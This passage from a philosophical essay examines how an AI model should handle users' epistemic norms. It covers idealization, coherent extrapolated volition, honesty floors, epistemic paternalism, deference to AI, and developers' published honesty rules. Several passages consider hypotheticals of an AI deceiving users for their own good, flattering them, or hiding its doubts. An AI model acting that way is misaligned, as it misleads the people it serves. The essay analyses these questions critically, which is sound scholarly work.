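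Connie Rosati questions the authority of a person's fully informed self. Taking in everything about every possible life would require a different memory, imagination and temperament, and would probably change what the person cared about. The actual person can reasonably ask why such a different being's wishes should determine what is good for her. Suppose the fully informed Adam has lived through many betrayals and now finds friendship naive. Although he has more experience than the actual Adam, Adam may see him as a warning and choose not to follow his wishes.

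According to a review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stich argues against Railton that rational people could still disagree about morality even under ideal conditions. A system that idealized Adam and a strict evidentialist might therefore make both well informed without bringing them to agree about loyalty.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for building idealization into an AI system is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which concerns a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity, not an assistant with one user. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition.

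The AI would work out humanity's volition by predicting what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Each of these conditions requires some standard of reasoning.

| Condition | What the AI does | What a standard has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Adds facts that the AI knows | What counts as knowledge |
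| Thought faster | Gives people more time and mental power | Which mental habits count as thinking |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Applies people's wishes about their own character | Which wishes prevail when they conflict |
| Had grown up farther together | Predicts how people would influence one another | Which influences are worth including |

The first condition is simple in Fred's case, because the AI knows where the diamond is and anyone can check by opening the box. In Adam's case, John may be the only person who knows whether the cocaine is his, and the AI has only the evidence and its own credence of 0.31 that John is innocent. If the AI gives the imagined Adam that credence as knowledge, it has already applied the evidentialist standard, and his loyalty can't affect the result. If it gives him only the observations, such as the bag in the room and the missed classes,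 he will interpret them loyally and arrive at 0.41 again. "If Adam knew more" can therefore mean two different things, and Adam's own mind doesn't determine which one the AI should use.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second condition with someone who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find and prefer a simpler way with another week to think. The condition also covers thinking smarter, by giving existing mental processes more computing power. This clearly helps when the processes are sound. But suppose that each time Ruth thinks about a flood, she doubles her previous odds. Her estimate rises from 6 percent to 11.3, then to 20.3 and 33.8, and after enough thought she is almost certain of a flood. To avoid this, the AI has to classify the repeated doubling as an error instead of speeding it up, which requires a standard that more thinking time doesn't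 supply.

The third condition draws on standards that people already hold. Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect others, but the AI sees that he is acting out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. This case is fairly easy because Fred rejects his own motive, which Adam doesn't do. Adam may wish to be both a more loyal friend and a fairer judge of people, and improving at one could make him worse at the other.

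Under the proposal, the AI should act where people's wishes converge and leave options open where they don't. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. People's wishes about how the AI should extrapolate their wishes also count, and could lead it to rewrite or replace the method.

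Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of when an extrapolation is unreliable. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred's volition is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. Adam resembles Fred if he won't look at the evidence but would later blame his assistant for letting him rent a room to a drug dealer. But if Adam would instead say, "If John turns out to be guilty, I'll still have been right to believe him," he has accepted the risk, and his loyalty isn't muddled in this way.

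As safeguards, the proposal says that extrapolations with a lot of spread, muddle or distance should have more power to stop an action than to start one, and that the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing if the result is too chaotic. Yudkowsky also warns people against extrapolating their friends' wishes beyond what those friends would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering. In his example, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks a very powerful AI needs different precautions, because granting a wish Fred doesn't understand could kill him.

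But the AI can't discover its first method by asking what people want, because asking already requires a method. Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He hopes a satisfactory starting method would improve itself, and acknowledges that different starting methods might settle on different final ones, each the best by its own criterion. He doesn't mind this as long as each leads to a good future. That is reasonable if the possible futures are all pleasant, but it doesn't settle whether Adam's norm is a mistake.

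### Three idealizations of a loyal friend

Adam's case can show how much the choice of method matters. He believes loyalty requires him to think John innocent if he can. As a friend, he has a credence of 0.41 in John's innocence, but as John's possible landlord he uses the 0.31 that the evidence supports. Adam would gain 65 from renting John the spare room if John is innocent and lose 35 if he is guilty. He should therefore offer the room only if the chance of innocence is above 35 percent, so as things stand he won't.

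A system could idealize Adam by adding facts. Suppose it finds messages on a shared account that are twice as likely if John is guilty as if he is innocent. An impartial observer, or Adam as a landlord, would lower the odds that John is innocent from 31:69 to 31:138, a probability of about 18 percent. As a friend, Adam interprets the messages correctly but starts from his loyal estimate, so his odds fall from 41:59 to 41:118, or about 26 percent. The new evidence changes his conclusion but not his norm, since his odds are still about one and a half times the impartial observer's.

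Other kinds of facts might change the norm, but only if Adam holds it because of its effects. For example, he might drop it if he learned that people can doubt a friend and still support him wholeheartedly.

A different method is to make Adam consistent. He has two credences in the same claim, and consistency requires him to settle on one, but not on any particular one. He could use 31 percent in both roles, or 41, or something in between. The system could choose the figure that requires the smallest change, or keep whichever commitment Adam is surer of, but consistency doesn't require either rule.

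Finally, the system could apply Adam's own views about good reasoning. Suppose he thinks a good friend should believe the most hopeful figure the evidence allows. In Cusimano and Lombrozo's first experiment, participants put that limit at 54 percent on average for the human characters. By this standard Adam has been too suspicious, perhaps because the rumours about drug dealers affected him more than he thinks they should. The idealized Adam raises his credence to 0.54, which is further from what the standard theory recommends than the actual Adam's credence was.

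| What the system does | Credence that John is innocent | Offer the room? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Adam as he is | 41% as a friend, 31% as a landlord | No |
| Adds the messages | 26% as a friend, 18% as a landlord | No |
| Makes him consistent | 31% to 41% | Depends on the figure |
| Applies his view of good reasoning | 54% | Yes |

If a system both added the messages and applied Adam's own standard, the most hopeful figure would fall from 54 percent to about 37, and Adam should offer the room, but only barely. With the messages and the impartial starting point, the figure would be 18 percent, and he clearly shouldn't. Both versions of Adam are consistent and know the same facts, and they differ only in whether the system kept his loyal standard or replaced it.

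So if designers report that a system serves "what Adam would want on reflection", they have left out the standard of reflection, which determines the answer. There is also too little evidence on whether people give up such norms after hearing the arguments to predict which of these idealized versions the actual Adam would become.

### Why the standards keep multiplying

A system might choose how to idealize Adam without consulting him, by consulting him as he is, or by consulting an idealized version of him. Each approach has difficulties.

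Even giving Adam all the facts, which seems like the most neutral method because almost everyone prefers to avoid factual mistakes, leaves him to decide how much loyalty is worth. No fact about John settles that. The order in which Adam learns things may also matter, even if he eventually reads the same material. He may come to regard loyalty as sacred if he first reads about people whose friends abandoned them after false accusations, or as a weakness if he first reads about people whose friends deceived them for years, and then interpret everything else in that light.

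Idealizing Adam by his present views about reasoning respects him more, but those views may conflict with one another, as his views about friendship do, and they may be mistaken. Suppose he thinks the only fair way to reflect on John is to talk to people who love John. A system that idealized him by this rule would never expose the rule to criticism. It also isn't obvious that his views about reasoning should overrule his other commitments. If a principle he accepts about evidence implies that he should abandon John, he may sensibly take that as a reason to doubt the principle.

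The system could instead use the method that an idealized Adam would choose. But it needs a method to produce that Adam, and asking a still more idealized Adam for one raises the same problem. It could require that the Adam a method produces would choose that method again, but too many methods pass this test. Whether Adam is idealized by strict evidentialism or by loyalty, he would recommend the method used to idealize him. Even a thoroughly indoctrinated cult member might sincerely recommend the cult's training to everyone else.

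Greater capability alone wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose two copies of an AI are deciding whether loyalty can ever justify a belief. The first suggests using the methods that have given it well-calibrated forecasts. The second objects that forecasts can't test the answer, because two sides can agree on every probability the evidence supports and still disagree about what Adam ought to believe. The first then proposes looking up what their developers thought and idealizing their views. The second asks what "idealize" means, and answering that requires the kind of standard they were trying to choose.

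A standard for belief partly determines what counts as a mistake, so a bad idealization can be hard to recognize. If an AI idealizes Adam badly, the resulting Adam may be content with his beliefs and with the process that produced them. There may be no failure that everyone would agree on, as there is when a badly designed bridge falls down.

### Ways to stop the regress

One way to stop is to fix a minimal standard in advance. It might require consistent credences and some attention to freely available evidence, or use a measure of success like Trout's, which favours efficient reasoning that reliably leads to significant true beliefs. A fixed standard gives the system a definite starting point that people can inspect and dispute. But a weak standard leaves most of the problem unsolved, since Adam could be consistent by using 41 percent in every role. A standard strong enough to require 31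 percent would decide between loyalty and evidence before Adam had any say, so designers who choose it should defend it as a correction and not describe it as his own considered view.

Letting Adam's higher-order norms (his views about how he ought to reason) decide has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The result is recognizably his, and the system can correct biases he would disown. If he thinks a friend should be hopeful but not gullible, for example, the system can warn him when he is being gullible by his own standards. But it can't correct the higher-order norms themselves, and when they conflict, it has to choose between them. This approach works best for small changes to his reasoning, where the system can explain the result and Adam can say whether he accepts it.

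A more cautious approach is to keep several idealizations and act only where they agree. The versions of Adam above disagree about the room, but they could all agree that he should go with John to the disciplinary hearing. If he values standing by John enough, the trip is worth making at either 26 or 54 percent. They could also agree that he should ask John about the messages before offering a lease. An assistant could help him do both without deciding whether loyalty justifies a belief.

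But agreement depends on which versions the system consults. If it included an Adam who had come to see all friendship as naive, that Adam might stay away from the hearing, and then the versions would no longer agree. To leave him out, the system would need a reason to think his reflection had gone wrong. Designers could include only versions that the actual Adam recognizes as improvements, but this makes his present views decisive again. Still, the system doesn't need to rank the versions it includes, and one bad extrapolation is less likely to make it do something drastic.

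Waiting for the idealized versions to agree can also do harm. If John needs an answer about the room before the hearing, doing nothing means refusing him, which is what the most pessimistic Adam would have chosen anyway. The assistant can instead tell the actual Adam that the room is a good bet by his own standard of friendship but a bad one on the evidence alone, and explain why the two differ. The idealized versions then provide arguments that Adam can consider and reject. The assistant doesn't have to pretend that one of them has already made the choice for him, though he may still choose badly.

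## When a system should follow a person's norms and when it should not

An assistant that leaves Adam to make up his own mind about John still has to estimate whether John is innocent and decide what to say if Adam asks for that estimate. Recent proposals differ on how much a user's norms should control the estimate and the answer.

### A floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think developers shouldn't train AI systems to match the preferences people reveal, because even widely shared preferences can be very harmful. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. They regard this tolerance of bribery as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, but a system that learned it would help keep those institutions bad.

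They instead propose a floor that no user or culture can lower. A system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it can adapt its manner, for example by switching language or assuming the user's local law. It can also adapt its advice where people weigh values differently, such as independence and family duty. Such a difference is legitimate if no external benchmark shows that one side is right and serving either side stays above the floor.

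By this test, only part of Ruth's caution about floods is up to her. How often rivers like hers flood is a benchmark for the estimate, so the assistant should keep the estimate at 6 percent. No benchmark determines how much she should pay for safety, so she can decide that herself. The floor applies only to the assistant. If Adam asks, the assistant must tell him that the evidence supports 31 percent, but the proposal doesn't forbid him to believe 41 percent.

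The floor rules out flattery, and it also rules out lies that would do the user good. Take Marc, the student who has a 70 percent chance of doing well in statistics if he works and a 20 percent chance if he doesn't. Suppose that if an assistant tells him this, he is as likely to give up as to work, but that if it tells him he has a 95 percent chance, he will certainly work. The truth then gives him a 45 percent chance of success, and the lie gives him 70. Whether the assistant lies depends on how its designers include honesty:

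Honesty as one good among others: max over all answers of (outcome + w × honesty)

Honesty as a constraint: max over honest answers of outcome

Here w is the weight the designers give to honesty. However large w is, a large enough benefit will outweigh it, so Kazeev and Phan choose the constraint. They call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images" because a sycophantic assistant deceives people to win their approval and a paternalistic one deceives them to improve their lives. The assistant can still choose what to emphasize, for example that working would more than triple Marc's chances. Kazeev and Phan accept that honesty will have made him worse off if he gives up anyway.

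Kazeev and Phan are more flexible about persuasion. They would let an assistant draft a one-sided sales pitch, but not invent a customer's testimonial. They would also let it omit information where the law requires, as under the European "right to be forgotten", if it discloses the omission as far as the law allows.

Kazeev and Phan argue that none of the floor's standards depends on what a population prefers, though critics may say that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are just the values of the modern West. They admit that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition, but argue that accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on the system's own probabilities, and lawfulness on whether officials apply rules predictably.

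This reply shows that the floor has definite standards, but not that they should override other values. A rule that officials must always hire relatives would be easy to check with a family tree, but that wouldn't make it a good rule. Kazeev and Phan argue more convincingly that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people pursue almost any goal, which they call "an objectivity of means, not of ends". For example, a loyal friend and a wary landlord can both use an accurate estimate of the probability that John is innocent. The argument is weaker for people who want a belief for its own sake.

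### Rules that people can contest

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) proposes that AI systems have a constitution, an explicit set of norms for forming and expressing beliefs, and compares two kinds. A "Platonic" constitution assumes that there is a correct way to reason and holds the system to it, which includes judging an argument on its logic and evidence, whoever makes it. A "Liberal" constitution sets out procedures that protect people's ability to inquire together. It privileges no method of reasoning, and people can challenge and revise its norms.

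In Loi's own tests, some models rated the same argument differently depending on its supposed source. Loi thinks models should ignore the source only where they can check a claim directly, as with a mathematical proof. Most of what an assistant hears is testimony, and how much weight testimony deserves depends on who is speaking. John's denial is weak evidence for Adam, because a guilty student would probably deny it too. If a student who had fallen out with John said the cocaine wasn't John's, that would be stronger evidence.

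A Platonic constitution could include a rule to trust people more when they speak against their own interests. Loi objects that how much speaking out harms the speaker varies so much between people and institutions that nobody could finish writing such rules. An apparent sacrifice can also be a sales technique. Loi prefers the Liberal constitution mainly because designers don't know enough to specify good reasoning in advance. A system should instead be able to explain why it gave a piece of evidence the weight it did, answer objections, and change its approach when an objection is good.

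Loi adapts a test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon to decide which norms belong in the constitution. A policy for forming beliefs is acceptable if nobody who wants inquiry to remain cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. An assistant that gave everyone Ruth's doubled flood risk would fail this test, because her neighbours couldn't correct for a distortion they didn't know about. Adam's habit of looking only for evidence in John's favour might pass at a disciplinary hearing, where someone else argues the other side. It is harder to defend when Adam is alone with an assistant that agrees with him. Loi describes sycophancy in similar terms, as a bias towards what the user wants with nobody to challenge it.

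The two proposals overlap considerably in practice. Loi's eight principles include calibration and openness about reasons, while Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish their floor and let people contest it. Loi's test also contains a floor, because it counts only objections from people who share the goal of good collective inquiry. Someone who cares more about loyal friends than about accurate ones may not share that goal. Choosing whose objections count is another form of the regress of standards that arises with idealization.

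### Interfering for someone's own good

An assistant might also try to improve what Ruth herself believes. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described a courtroom version of this in 1991. Judges keep some evidence, such as hearsay or a defendant's past crimes, from jurors who might give it too much weight. The jurors know less but are more likely to reach the right verdict. Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* defines epistemic paternalism as interfering with how people inquire, without consulting them, in order to leave them with better beliefs or understanding.

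Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that such interference is sometimes justified. According to the University of Kent's *New publication on Epistemic Paternalism*, the argument starts from people's tendency to overestimate their own reasoning. Most of us can see why others should use reasoning aids but not why we should. If so, offering help only to those who want it will miss many who need it.

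Bullock replies with a dilemma about why better beliefs are valuable. If they are valuable because they improve people's lives, the same reasoning will sometimes favour making beliefs worse. For example, a government could exaggerate the dangers of drugs to keep people away from them, or doctors could encourage a patient's comforting illusions. If better beliefs are valuable whether or not they improve anyone's life, it is hard to see why that value would justify overriding a competent adult. The first option is especially troubling for AI, because a system allowed to manage people's beliefs for their own good would have a reason to lie to Marc.

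An assistant isn't being paternalistic when it gives Ruth its estimate at her request, but it would be if it hid photographs of an old flood because it expected her to make too much of them. The case for hiding them is weaker than the case for hiding evidence from a jury, because a juror's mistake could send someone else to prison, whereas the house and the money are Ruth's. To hide evidence safely, the assistant would also have to know what else she might learn from it. The photographs might show, for example, that the water came in through the back door, which she would need to know when placing a barrier.

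People can also agree to correction in advance. Ruth might ask the assistant to tell her whenever she seems to be doubling the odds. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call this kind of arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the person's goals. As Ahlstrom-Vij points out, consent doesn't help with people too sure of themselves to ask. But an assistant can still disagree with them openly and give its reasons, which leaves them free to ignore it.

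### When people should defer to a system

If a system reasons better than its users, they may have good reason to defer to it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a principle of epistemic deference for machines far more capable than people. He argues that such a machine's beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, and that "we should therefore defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible." Bostrom applies this to questions about what people value as well as questions of fact. On this view, a superintelligence could tell Adam whether loyalty ever justifies a belief.

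The usual reason for deferring to anyone is their track record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out a strong version of this argument, in which a reliable system's answer should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Suppose a system answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, Ruth answers 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions they will disagree on about 34, and the system will be right on about 27 of those and Ruth on the other seven. If Ruth sometimes sides with herself but can't tell which seven she has right, she will do worse than if she had always deferred.

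Lange nevertheless thinks people should keep their own reasons. Users may start to treat a successful system as infallible, and assume that it has already considered whatever they know. If the system is opaque, they also give up their own reasons without getting any in return. On Lange's view, a user should defer to a system with a well-established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
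- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A person or another system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user knows something that the system has plausibly not considered.

The last condition could help Ruth find some of the seven questions on which she is right.

The first condition matters most for epistemic norms, because people can check a system's answers to some questions much more easily than to others. Lange thinks few current systems meet the requirements for deference, but that medical imaging systems can come close if they do one well-defined job, go through rigorous clinical testing, and give doctors a way to question odd results.

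A flood-forecasting system could earn deference in a similar way, since its forecasts can be checked each year against which rivers flooded. If they have been more accurate than Ruth's, she has good reason to defer to the system about the chance of a flood. That record gives her much less reason to defer to it about whether people ought to assume the worst, because no later event will show who was right. The best available check is expert opinion, and people don't agree on who the experts are about what friends owe each other.

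*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Matthew Adelstein (who writes as Bentham's Bulldog), describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman for deciding which AI systems to trust on questions that people can't check. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to follow different rules of reasoning, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would find out which rules produced the best answers in areas where people can check them, such as mathematics and forecasting, then trust the systems that follow those rules on philosophical questions.

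The plan could settle part of the disagreement with Ruth, who says that official records understate the risk of floods. Suppose one system gives rivers like hers a 6 percent chance of flooding each year and another gives them 11.3 percent. If 6 percent is correct, the evidence will take about 180 independent yearly observations, on average, to favour the first system by 20 to 1. Ruth won't live long enough to observe one river that many times, but a system that forecasts several hundred separate rivers could collect that many observations in a year. If the records do understate the risk, the same test could prove her right.

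The test wouldn't settle Adam's case, since systems that agree on every forecast can still disagree about loyalty. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning about unverifiable questions may differ from good reasoning about verifiable ones, and may depend on starting with the right intuitions. A reader commenting on the website of Forethought, the research organization that published the essay, suggests also asking whether the systems' basic norms are plausible in themselves. That seems sensible, but it means relying on human judgement about norms, so the system's success elsewhere can't be the whole reason for trusting it.

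The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that training a system to serve people could damage its philosophical judgement. Nobody has established what values ultimately are, so a competent philosopher should be unsure. On some still plausible views, moral facts override what people want. A system that takes these views seriously can't be certain that it ought to do what people want. Training that rewards such certainty might push the system towards a convenient philosophy, such as the view that there are no moral facts, or teach it to hide its doubts.

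A milder version of this could affect an ordinary assistant. If developers train it to respect Ruth's norms, it might learn to regard them as correct. One remedy is to separate judging a norm from acting on it. The assistant could tell Ruth that her rule is mistaken and still order the flood barrier she wants, just as a lawyer may follow a client's instructions after advising against them. This remedy is less reassuring for the kind of system Wei Dai has in mind, a powerful one whose aims change with its philosophical conclusions.

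In an interview with Forethought, Wei Dai discussed whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students, though this is one person's impression. People may struggle to tell when any lag has ended, because it is hard to evaluate philosophy better than one's own.

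### A pessimist and a medical test

Suppose a user called Nora always assumes the worst, and asks an assistant whether she should have a test for a serious disease. Two percent of people with her symptoms have it. The test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. Treatment always works but has unpleasant side effects. In invented units, the untreated disease does 1,000 units of harm, treatment does 200, and the test does 5.

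At these costs, treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 200/1,000, or 20 percent. A positive result multiplies the odds by nine, from 2:98 to 18:98, which is a probability of about 16 percent. Nora shouldn't have the treatment even if the test is positive, so there is no point in having the test. More generally, if she would be treated after a positive result and not after a negative one, the test is worth

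0.9 × P(disease) × M − P(positive) × 200 − 5

where M is the cost of leaving the disease untreated. The assistant could handle her pessimism in three ways.

| | Chance of disease | Cost of leaving it untreated | Chance after a positive result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt her pessimism | 3.9% | 1,000 | 27% | 4 |
| Correct it | 2% | 1,000 | 16% | −5 |
| Keep the estimate and use her stated caution | 2% | 2,000 | 16% | 8 |

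If the assistant adopts her pessimism by doubling the odds of disease, the test seems worth doing and a positive result seems to justify treatment. But if the costs are as stated and the chance of disease is really 2 percent, testing and then treating everyone who tests positive has an expected loss of about 10. For every patient like Nora whom this plan helps, more than five healthy people undergo treatment they don't need.

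If the assistant corrects Nora instead, it advises against the test. That is good advice if 1,000 accurately measures how bad the untreated disease would be for her. But the assistant hasn't asked her whether it does, and it may be treating her caution as a mistake about probability.

The third approach is to keep the estimate at 2 percent and ask her about the caution. The assistant could ask whether she would accept a treatment if more than five people in her position had it needlessly for each one it helped. Suppose she says yes, because she has two small children and would count untreated disease as twice as bad as the standard figure. Treatment is then worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 10 percent, and the test is worth having. A rough answer is enough, since the assistant's advice changes only if she counts the disease as at least about 1.6 times as bad as the standard figure.

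Adopting her pessimism would have led to the same test, but it would have done so even if her answer had been no. It would also leave her with a misleading number, and a doctor who then allowed for caution again would count the stakes twice.

Before treating Nora's pessimism as caution, though, the assistant should ask what it is based on. She may know something relevant, which is Lange's fourth reason not to defer. Suppose her mother had the disease, and that this triples Nora's odds of having it. A positive result would then mean a 36 percent chance of disease, and the test would be worth about 18 even at the standard costs. The assistant's estimate would have been too low for Nora, and she would have been right to worry.

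The third approach also depends on Nora being able to say how bad different outcomes would be for her. People's answers to such questions can change with the wording, so the assistant may need to ask in more than one way. If the clinic can test only a few people each week, outcomes for other people matter too, because Nora would be taking a place that someone at higher risk may need.

### When the belief itself matters

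So far, Nora's pessimism has served to keep a disease from going untreated, and an assistant can do that for her without sharing her belief. Suppose instead that she expects the worst so that bad news will hurt less. Booking a test doesn't give her that protection, and telling her that the chance is 2 percent may take it away. Changing how much weight the calculation gives to untreated disease wouldn't help, because she wants to expect bad news.

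The assistant's report then has consequences of its own. In Bullock's medical examples, telling patients about a drug's side effects can bring those side effects on, and some evidence suggests that informed patients suffer more anxiety and pain. Some evidence also suggests that positive illusions about an illness can improve health. An assistant that considers only which test or treatment to recommend will overlook the effect of telling the patient what it thinks.

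Sometimes the assistant can avoid the problem by saying less. Medical ethicists have long debated whether patients have a right not to know about their own condition. If Nora says she doesn't want to hear the figure, the assistant can book the test without mentioning it. This doesn't deceive her, because she knows there is a figure and has chosen not to hear it. But she may still guess it. If the assistant suggests an appointment in three months, she will probably conclude that the figure isn't worrying.

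Silence won't be enough if Nora wants the assistant to agree that she is ill, or if Brian wants it to agree that his marriage will last. Kazeev and Phan's floor forbids a system from asserting what it believes is false, so the assistant has to decline. Their argument that accuracy helps with almost any goal doesn't justify this refusal to Nora, because accuracy gets in the way of her goal. A better justification is that she will want to rely on the assistant's word another day. If it says whatever she needs to hear, she won't know whether to believe it when it tells her that a lump is harmless.

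Nora could answer that she isn't asking for a general policy and only wants the assistant to agree with her until the results come back. It could pretend to agree if she asked it to. That wouldn't deceive her, but it might not help her either, since she would know it was pretending.

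## What current AI systems do and how it affects users

Two leading developers have published rules that cover requests like Nora's. Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI does the same for ChatGPT and its other products in its Model Spec.

### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic published and uses in training, asks Claude to be more honest than most people. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift it dislikes. Honesty is meant to work almost like an absolute rule, though it isn't one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also rules out white lies. In one of its examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the assistant breaks the rule if it assures him that she will.

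Both developers allow pretence the user asks for. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which speaker and listener both know don't express the speaker's own view. Claude can therefore play a role, or even lie to a user who has told it to. OpenAI lets users switch off the honesty rule with an explicit instruction, but not with a hint. So either assistant could probably pretend openly for Nora if she asked.

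Businesses that build products on these models can also give them instructions, and developers differ in what they allow. OpenAI lets a business have the assistant argue from one point of view, such as opposition to affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know this. A company could presumably build a marriage coach that is always hopeful, and Brian might mistake its optimism for a neutral estimate. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. Askell and Carlsmith let a business give Claude another name and personality, but don't let it use Claude to give users false information that could deceive them.

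Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's confidence to rest on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this leads it to disagree with official scientific or government bodies. They also want Claude to express no more or less confidence than it has. So if Claude thinks there is a 31 percent chance that John is innocent, it couldn't raise that estimate to 41 percent to suit Adam, or keep the estimate and tell him 41 percent.

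OpenAI ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking doesn't determine how often a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the model has a credence of p that its answer is right. Its expected scores are

Confident answer: 4p

Hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

No answer: 2

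When an answer has more than a 50 percent chance of being right, stating it confidently scores best. Below 50 percent, not answering scores best, so hedging never has an advantage. If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead of 0, the ranking stays the same, but hedging becomes the best choice between 50 and 87.5 percent. The size of the penalty therefore matters as much as the order. OpenAI partly sets the penalty by asking for more explicit doubt when a mistake could do serious harm. The stakes can then affect how the assistant words its answer without changing its estimate of whether the answer is right.

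OpenAI also tells the assistant to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". These phrases make conversation easier, but they could mislead Nora. "It might be serious" could describe a 2 percent or a 20 percent chance, and a habitual pessimist will probably assume the higher one. She would do better to ask for a percentage.

Both developers try to prevent flattery. OpenAI wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however users word the question and whatever view they express, though the assistant can sympathize with their reasons. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and consider it dishonest to placate someone with a deliberately vague answer. Claude can still be kind in what it chooses to emphasize. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't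 claim that nothing could have saved the pet, but it can point out that the signs are much clearer in hindsight.

Both also want to protect users' independence of thought. OpenAI forbids the assistant from steering people towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant views. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions through their own reasoning. They worry that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging each of them slightly could make their views more alike.

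### A user who knowingly departs from the evidence

None of these passages covers a user like Adam, who knows what the evidence supports and thinks he ought to believe something else. The nearest case in Anthropic's constitution is tarot. Claude can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice, and the user can always ask what it really thinks. Similarly, Claude could explain what Adam ought to believe according to a demanding view of friendship. But unlike most tarot readings, Adam's view of friendship is about how to interpret the facts. Askell and Carlsmith also ask for more care when an answer given within a practice could cause harm, as with alternative medicine. That concern could apply to Adam, who may be about to choose a tenant.

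Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant would treat Adam's problem as two questions. It should use the evidence to answer the factual question of whether the cocaine is John's. Whether friends owe each other belief is a moral question, and on most moral questions the assistant should describe the main views without taking a side. This division is sensible, but Adam still has to make the hard decision about which of the two answers his belief should follow.

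OpenAI is firmer about delusions. Under a rule that users can't override, the assistant should support a person's feelings without affirming an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. In OpenAI's example, a user thinks that television newscasters can read his thoughts, and the assistant asks whether they have ever failed to mention what he was thinking. The question gently applies an evidentialist standard to someone who hasn't asked for it. Few people would object in his case. Brian's belief that there is no chance of divorce is also ungrounded, and the rule separates the two cases only by whether the belief might lead to distress.

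Developers keep revising the rules their assistants follow. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. If Adam writes "Since John is innocent, help me plan his move", he is relying on an unsupported premise. If the assistant points this out, Adam might reply that he knows and is standing by his friend.

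Askell and Carlsmith come closest to idealization when they say they hope Claude will help people in general reflect in ways those people would endorse, and see "more wisely and truly by their own lights". For most users, seeing truly is compatible with seeing by their own lights. The two may conflict for Adam, because the evidence supports 31 percent, while his own standards support 41. Anthropic mixes two approaches, holding what Claude itself asserts to a fixed evidential standard and appealing to reflection for the user's thinking.

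### Tests of updating on evidence

Published rules describe the behavior a developer is aiming for. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star", and OpenAI is still adjusting its systems to follow it more closely.

Part of the target is for a model's confidence to follow the evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this in *From Evidence to Belief* with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Under Bayes' rule, confidence in a hypothesis should rise with evidence for it, fall with evidence against it, and stay the same when the evidence is irrelevant. The models answered questions in science, trivia and arithmetic, first with no supporting passage and then with passages of several kinds, and stated their confidence each time. These are GPT-4o's averages on the science questions.

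| Passage | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Supports the right answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Supports it, with contradictory sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Reaches the right answer by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |
| Concerns something else | 86.1% | 70% |
| Conflicts with the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |

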